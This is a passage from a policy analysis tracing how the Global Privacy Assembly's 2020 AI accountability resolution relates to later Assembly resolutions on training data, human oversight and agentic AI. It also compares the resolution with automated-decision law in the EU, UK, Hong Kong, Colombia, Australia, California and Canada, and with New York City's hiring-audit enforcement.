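The PCPD published guidance on ethical AI in 2021 for organisations that develop or use AI, and a model framework in 2024 that concentrates on those that buy AI systems from others. The framework is a useful addition because the resolution did not explain how a developer and its customer should divide the work. These two documents are the most plausible cases of the resolution influencing national guidance, since the PCPD also presented the resolution to the Assembly. That role also makes them weak evidence of influence, because the PCPD already favoured such measures in 2020 and would probably have written similar guidance without the vote.

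The same difficulty applies to the other main sponsors. The ICO did what paragraph 3 describes when it questioned employers about automated recruitment, but it also supervises those employers under British law. In Seoul in September 2025, Germany's deputy federal commissioner signed a joint declaration on AI with the South Korean and French authorities. The declaration's stated purpose, according to the BfDI's *Global Privacy Assembly* (2025), was to strengthen cooperation among supervisory authorities, which regulators have many reasons to want.

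### From general accountability to specific problems

The Assembly itself returned to AI several times. Its *Adopted Resolutions* page lists none on AI for 2021, but two of the seven resolutions from 2023 concern it. One covers generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content), and the other covers AI in employment, the subject for which the working group had lacked volunteers in 2021.

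In 2024 the members adopted a resolution endorsing data protection certification. This overlaps with the request in paragraph 5 but is not quite the same, because a company can be certified for handling personal data well without anyone examining its AI. A 2025 resolution on digital education suggested a data protection certification for schools and other educational institutions.

The other two resolutions of 2025 are about AI itself. *GPA 2025* (2025), an analysis by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, describes both in detail and presents them as a departure from the broad approach regulators had taken until then.

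The first, the Global Privacy Assembly's *Resolution on the collection, use and disclosure of personal data* (2025), covers the data that developers use to train AI models and fine-tune them (train them further for a particular purpose). Australia's regulator sponsored it. Its eight principles are a lawful and fair basis, limits on purpose, data minimisation, transparency, accuracy, security, accountability with privacy by design, and the rights of the people concerned.

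Two of these, purpose limitation and data minimisation, address gaps in the twelve measures. The members wanted developers to consider whether they could train a model without personal data. They also stated that developers do not automatically have a lawful basis for using personal data just because the data are public. This matters for language models, which are trained largely on text from the internet.

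The members also committed themselves to more in 2025. They had promised in 2020 to work with organisations and promote good practice. They now resolved to coordinate enforcement on generative AI, to apply a consistent standard, and to share developments in education, compliance and enforcement. The Future of Privacy Forum reports no deadline for any of these steps.

The eight principles resemble the 2020 resolution, but they more likely derive from much older texts. The Future of Privacy Forum compares them to the data protection principles of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, and to the Fair Information Practice Principles that preceded those. Accountability, one of the eight, is also an OECD principle, so its inclusion is not evidence that the drafters took it from the 2020 resolution.

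### When is human oversight meaningful?

The Global Privacy Assembly's *Resolution on meaningful human oversight of decisions involving AI systems* (2025) is more closely linked to the 2020 resolution. Canada's regulator submitted the 2025 resolution on behalf of the AI working group, and it covers a subject from the group's 2020 survey that is not a separate measure among the 2020 resolution's twelve.

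The 2025 resolution lists six considerations for judging whether oversight is meaningful. The table applies them to the previous section's hypothetical employer, which uses a scoring system to reduce 10,000 applications to 500.

| Consideration | What it means | In the recruitment example |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | The overseer has effective control and can act independently | A recruiter can reinstate a rejected applicant without special permission |
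| Clarity of role | The organisation sets out in advance what the overseer does with the system's decisions and how to consider its outputs | Written instructions explain how much weight to give the score |
| Knowledge and expertise | The overseer has suitable training and knows when an output needs more scrutiny | The recruiter knows that the system often misreads foreign qualifications |
| Resources | The overseer has enough resources to do the work | The recruiter has time to read the application as well as the score |
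| Timing and effectiveness | The overseer can agree with the decision, contest it or reduce its impact | The review takes place while jobs are still open |
| Evaluation and accountability | The organisation judges overseers by whether they carried out the oversight, not by what they decided | The employer does not penalise a recruiter for often disagreeing with the system |

A clerk who confirms a score after only a glance might satisfy measure 8 but would probably fail several of these tests. The clerk would certainly fail the first if the employer did not allow the clerk to change the result.

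The members also distinguished oversight from review. Oversight can happen at any stage of a decision, and review is the part of it that may come only afterwards. If a recruiter spent three minutes on each of the 9,500 rejected applications, the work would take 475 hours, or about twelve working weeks. Reviewing applications only on request would take nine and a half hours if 2% of those applicants asked, but it would miss anyone who didn't ask. The employer could therefore have recruiters check a random sample as well as every contested case.

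The members listed tools organisations can use to make oversight work in practice: explaining its purpose, training, designing the process, escalating difficult cases, keeping documents, making assessments, testing the process and evaluating outcomes. The list is more practical than anything in the 2020 text. But as the Future of Privacy Forum presents it, it contains no numerical standard, such as a minimum time per case, so an employer and a regulator could still disagree about whether three minutes is enough.

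The members agreed to promote this common understanding, encourage organisations to appoint competent overseers, and support technology that makes AI decisions easier to explain. They also agreed to use the AI working group to share knowledge and good practice on oversight. Paragraph 3 of the 2020 resolution does not include this task.

The 2020 resolution probably had some influence on the 2025 text, because the same working group was responsible for both. But the 2025 text also clearly draws on legislation. In it, the members acknowledge that some privacy laws already give people a right not to be subject to automated decisions. The Future of Privacy Forum compares this to Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, which took effect before the 2020 resolution.

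The three resolutions of 2025 passed almost unanimously. The Future of Privacy Forum found only one abstention in the public documents, by the United States Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and privacy rules. The commission had belonged to the AI working group in 2021. An abstention has no legal effect, but many of the largest AI developers are American, and it will be harder to promote common standards to them without their home regulator's support.

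Some authorities promote the Assembly's resolutions. For example, PrivCom Bermuda, the island's privacy regulator, has advised all organisations to follow the practices in a set of them. The Future of Privacy Forum noticed that the 2025 resolutions did not mention regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test new products under a regulator's supervision. This omission is relevant to paragraph 3 because a sandbox is one of the most practical ways for an authority to work with an AI developer before a system reaches the public.

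### The 2026 Assembly and AI agents

At its November 2026 meeting in Brussels, the Assembly adopted further resolutions on AI in education and on agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The education resolution has eleven principles and six commitments, according to *AI and Education*, which the CNIL published on 3 December 2026. The CNIL, the French regulator, chairs the working group on digital education.

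The twelve measures include counterparts to several of the eleven principles, such as those on impact assessment, automated decisions, and transparency and accountability. Other principles cover subjects that the 2020 resolution left to organisations, including one on roles and responsibilities and another on procurement and data processing agreements. A school that buys a tutoring system depends on its contract much as the employer in the recruitment example does.

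The commitments are also more definite than those in paragraph 3. Members are to encourage use of the resolution in writing further guidelines, promote it to policymakers, and follow up on it with international organisations and children's rights groups. They also emphasise the need for a legal framework for AI in education, much as in 2020 they encouraged governments to consider legislation.

The shortage of expertise that the working group investigated in 2021 was still on the agenda at the Assembly's 2026 meeting. Guernsey Press' *ODPA at Global Privacy Assembly* (2026) reports that Guernsey's regulator led a panel with colleagues from Brazil, East Africa and Korea on how regulators can be effective in the age of AI, and why partnership matters for new and smaller authorities. *개보위, 글로벌 프라이버시 리더십 발휘* (방, 2026), published on the first day of the meeting, reports that South Korea's regulator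 planned to propose ways of strengthening authorities in emerging economies and to lead a workshop on carrying out the Assembly's strategic plan for 2027 to 2030.

National regulators had begun to deal with agents before the Assembly voted. Spain's authority published guidance on 18 February 2026, summarised in *AEPD Publishes Guidance On Agentic Artificial Intelligence From A Data Protection Perspective* (Iglesias, 2026). The regulator considers responsibility harder to establish when an agent acts autonomously, especially if the agent uses other companies' services. It expects the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, to design and document the data flows. The twelve measures already included records and an accountable human, but both are harder to provide when an agent books a trip through five companies' websites.

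Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which leads the EU's supervision of several global technology companies, went beyond guidance in late 2026 by raising concerns with them about AI agents that connect to people's email and private messages. Several companies had planned to train models on data from those messages. The regulator announced in its *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026) of 4 December that they had committed not to do so.

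This is close to what paragraph 3 describes, an authority working with AI developers to change their practices. But the Irish statement does not mention the resolution. The regulator told the companies that training on private communications would breach the GDPR, and said it would take further action where necessary.

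## Which of its requests have become legal duties?

In paragraph 4 of the resolution, the Assembly's members encourage governments to consider whether their data protection laws need amending to make organisations' legal duties on AI accountability clear, where such provisions do not yet exist. They do not specify which of the twelve measures should become law. The request is mild, given that most respondents to the Assembly's survey put legislation first among the things governments could do.

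By December 2026, people in Germany and the United Kingdom had a legal right to an explanation of some automated decisions and to human intervention in them, but mainly under rules that predate the resolution. The EU had passed wider duties for high-risk AI and then postponed them to December 2027. Hong Kong relied on voluntary guidance, and Colombia on an instruction from its regulator. There is no good evidence that the resolution led to any of these rules.

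### What European law already required in 2020

The GDPR has applied since May 2018. When the Assembly voted, the GDPR covered both Germany and the United Kingdom, which was still in its Brexit transition. The United Kingdom later kept its own version, the UK GDPR.

Several of the resolution's twelve measures have close counterparts in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Under Article 5, an organisation must follow the data protection principles and be able to demonstrate that it does, which is nearly the resolution's definition of accountability. Article 35 requires an impact assessment before any use of personal data that is likely to create a high risk to people's rights. Article 22 restricts decisions that a system makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may make such decisions only if a contract requires it, a law allows it or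 the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention. Article 15 entitles people to information about "the logic involved" in these decisions, a phrase that also appears in measure 5.

The law therefore influenced the resolution more than the reverse. Paragraph 4 left the governments of the 27 EU countries with less to do than governments elsewhere.

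Lawyers disagreed for years about how much explanation the GDPR required. In 2025, the EU's Court of Justice confirmed in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that people are entitled to a genuine explanation of the logic and results of automated decisions, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court also ruled that a company claiming trade secrets must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. The resolution has no such procedure. In the EU, measure 7 thus became clearly enforceable through a judgment on an older law rather than through the new legislation that paragraph 4 envisages.

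### Germany and the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation that applies directly in Germany, has counterparts to more of the twelve measures. It is not a data protection law, so it is not quite what the members had in mind in paragraph 4. Its main duties concern high-risk systems, including those listed in Annex III for use in employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services.

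Those duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Less than a month before, the European Union adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Lawmakers said they delayed the duties because technical standards were late and countries had been slow to set up supervisory authorities. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* lists eight countries that had notified the European Commission of a contact point for AI supervision or were completing the process, and Germany is not among them.

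The postponed rules include the fundamental rights impact assessment, the nearest legal equivalent of measure 1. According to the European Commission's *Article 27*, before an organisation first uses a system, it must describe how, for how long and how often it will use the system, who is likely to be affected, the specific risks to them, how people will oversee the system, and what the organisation will do if harm occurs. It must update this information when circumstances change.

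The duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. A private employer that screens job applications would usually be exempt, even though the Act treats recruitment systems as high-risk. Organisations must send the results to a supervisory authority, but only public authorities must also put a summary in an EU database. Measure 4 could be read as asking for much more disclosure. The 2026 amendments also let organisations reuse parts of a GDPR impact assessment, which should reduce duplicate work.

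The other postponed duties reach the private employer too. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, organisations that use high-risk systems must:

- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, if they control them;
- assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it;
- monitor the system, and suspend its use and alert the authorities if they have reason to think it presents a risk;
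- tell people when a system makes, or helps to make, decisions about them.

In the recruitment example, the words "helps to make" mean that an employer could no longer avoid telling applicants about the scoring system by arguing that recruiters choose the 100 trainees. The minimum period for keeping logs protects applicants less. If an applicant complained seven months after a rejection, the employer might already have lawfully deleted the log.

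It is harder to tell whether the Act's right to an explanation applies yet. The European Commission's *Article 86* lets a person ask for the main elements of a decision and the role that a high-risk system from Annex III played in it. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right also covers decisions a human makes based on a system's output. AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, considers it relevant only where the GDPR gives no right to an explanation.

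The EU did not postpone the part of the Act that contains this right, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives the right's start date as 2 August 2026. But the right applies only when a system is high-risk, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. The amended Act also exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before that date unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A rejected applicant in Germany who relied on Article 86 today would therefore probably have a weak case.

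That exemption could last for years. According to the regulation's recitals, a developer that lawfully sold one unit of a system before the deadline may go on selling units of the same type and model. An employer could buy such a system in 2029 and have none of the high-risk duties, provided the design had not changed. But developers of hiring software often replace the underlying model, so many systems may lose the exemption quickly. Developers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

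Some relevant rules apply now. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) identifies transparency as the main new duty from August 2026, including telling people when they are interacting with certain AI systems and marking AI-generated content. This duty would cover an employer's interview chatbot but not a system that scores CVs without interacting with applicants.

The 2026 amendments also address the conflict between testing for bias and protecting sensitive data, which the Assembly's AI working group had struggled to analyse. Developers and users of AI may now process data on ethnicity, health and similar subjects if this is strictly necessary to detect or correct bias. They must show that other data would not work, delete the sensitive data afterwards and not share it with other parties. The employer in the recruitment example could therefore run such a test but could not send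 the applicants' ethnicity data to the developer. The new article does not require the employer to test for bias. Developers of high-risk systems will have to look for bias once the other postponed rules take effect.

### The United Kingdom's looser rules

The United Kingdom has changed its data protection law, but mainly to make automated decisions easier. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes this as a shift from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system that relies on safeguards. The change took effect on 5 February 2026 and does not apply to earlier decisions.

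An organisation may now let a system make significant decisions alone, but it must tell the people affected, let them comment on and contest the decision, and provide human intervention if they ask. Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* notes that stricter rules still apply to special category data, such as health or ethnicity. An employer that scores applicants only on their work experience has therefore gained more freedom than one that uses their medical records.

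This gives weaker protection than EU law to people who do not want to be judged by a machine. It is still close to measure 8, because the Assembly asked organisations only to make human intervention available on request, not to avoid automated decisions. The European Banking Federation had proposed much the same arrangement in the 2019 consultation. A government can therefore loosen its law and still satisfy this part of the resolution.

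Much depends on what counts as a decision made without meaningful human involvement. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance updated on 31 March, has new material on how organisations can tell whether a decision meets that description and on the safeguards they must provide.

### Hong Kong and Colombia

Hong Kong, whose privacy authority (the PCPD) presented the resolution, appears to have no statute on AI accountability. Its general privacy law, the Personal Data (Privacy) Ordinance, applies to AI systems that use personal data. The PCPD's 2021 guidance and 2024 framework cover many of the twelve measures, but both are voluntary. An employer there that never assessed its screening system would be ignoring the PCPD's advice, but that alone would not break the law.

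In August 2024 Colombia's regulator, the Superintendence of Industry and Commerce, issued External Circular 002, which instructs organisations on how to apply the country's 2012 data protection law to AI. Among other things, they must carry out and document a privacy impact study before they develop a system that is likely to create a high risk. The circular has more force than Hong Kong's guidance because the regulator can penalise breaches of the underlying law. But it is still a regulator's instruction, so a later head of the agency could replace it without a vote in Congress.

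### Australia, California and Canada

From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by Australia's Privacy Act must explain in their privacy policies how they use personal information in software that makes significant decisions about people or plays a substantial part in them. On 1 January 2027, California will begin enforcing rules that require businesses using automated technology for significant decisions to notify people beforehand, offer them an opt-out or an appeal to a human, and explain the outcome. The state's regulations also require risk assessments for such uses.

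The Australian rule covers a broad range of decisions, including those in which a human has the final say. But it requires only a general statement in a privacy policy, which few job applicants will read, and it corresponds only to part of measure 5. The Californian rules correspond to measures 5 and 7, and also to measure 8 if the business offers an appeal instead of an opt-out. An opt-out doesn't correspond to measure 8 because it lets a person avoid the system rather than correct its mistake.

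In *The ADM moment*, Min argues from these examples that privacy law, not AI law, will become the centre of AI regulation. AI laws control which systems enter the market, whereas privacy law applies every time an organisation processes personal data, so Min thinks it is better suited to AI agents. Min also expects the case for human oversight in AI laws to weaken as AI becomes more accurate than people. Min thinks the right to human involvement in privacy law would survive because it protects people's control over their own lives.

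This supports the members' decision to direct paragraph 4 at data protection laws. So does the timetable, since the Australian and Californian rules will start a year before the EU's high-risk duties. The argument is weaker for measures 2 and 3, because privacy law gives regulators little basis for checking a system's robustness or requiring operating logs, and it may not apply at all if the system uses no personal data.

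On 29 October 2026, Canada's privacy regulators were still asking for legislation. *Canada's federal, provincial, and territorial privacy commissioners and ombuds call for the* (2026) urged governments to "legally require" everyone who develops, buys or uses AI in health care to establish effective governance and accountability frameworks. The federal and Quebec authorities had both co-sponsored the 2020 resolution. The new request covers only health care, and Canada already has some relevant law. Quebec, for example, requires companies to tell people about fully automated decisions and to give reasons on request.

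The table compares seven requests with the law in the seven jurisdictions.

| Request | Law in force on 5 December 2026 | Law with a later start | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment (measure 1) | Germany and UK, for high-risk uses of personal data; California | Germany: fundamental rights, December 2027 | Colombia: instruction; Hong Kong: guidance |
| Records (measure 3) | Germany and UK: general records of data use | Germany: system logs, December 2027 | Hong Kong: guidance |
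| Disclosure of AI use (measure 5) | Germany and UK, for solely automated decisions; Quebec | Australia, 10 December 2026; California, January 2027; Germany: assisted decisions, December 2027 | Hong Kong: guidance |
| Explanation on request (measure 7) | Germany and UK, for solely automated decisions; Quebec | California, January 2027 | Hong Kong: guidance |
| Human intervention on request (measure 8) | Germany and UK, for solely automated decisions | California, January 2027, unless the business offers an opt-out | Hong Kong: guidance |
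| Human monitoring (measure 9) | None specific to AI | Germany, December 2027 | Hong Kong: guidance |
| Clear duties on AI accountability (paragraph 4) | None as broad as the twelve measures | Germany, for high-risk systems, December 2027 | Canada: regulators' request, for health care |

### Do organisations comply?

The best evidence on a law requiring published AI audits comes from New York City's Local Law 144, which covers hiring and also requires employers to notify candidates. The New York State Comptroller audited how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller judged the enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025, partly because the department's compliance reviews were inaccurate and it handled complaints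 poorly.

RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the auditors looked at 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance. The department had found one, so it missed at least 16. The figures are better evidence of what the department missed than of how many companies broke the law, because one company can account for several instances and the auditors called them only potential breaches.

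A statement from the Comptroller's office, republished by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), suggests why. The department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. An inspector who finds no audit on an employer's website cannot tell from the site whether the employer is breaking the law or does not use a covered tool. The same uncertainty affects the finding that only 5% of employers had posted the required reports. Complaints are unlikely to help, since applicants who don't know that a system screened them have no reason to complain.

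The city's department agreed to most of the audit's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Other places are adding similar duties. Illinois has required notice of AI use in employment decisions since January 2026, and has prohibited its discriminatory use (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). Australia's regulator will face a problem similar to New York's, because a privacy policy that omits automated decisions could mean either that the organisation makes none or that it has failed to disclose them. To find out which, the regulator would have to inspect the organisation's systems, and would need the kind of records and auditability described in measures 3 and 11.
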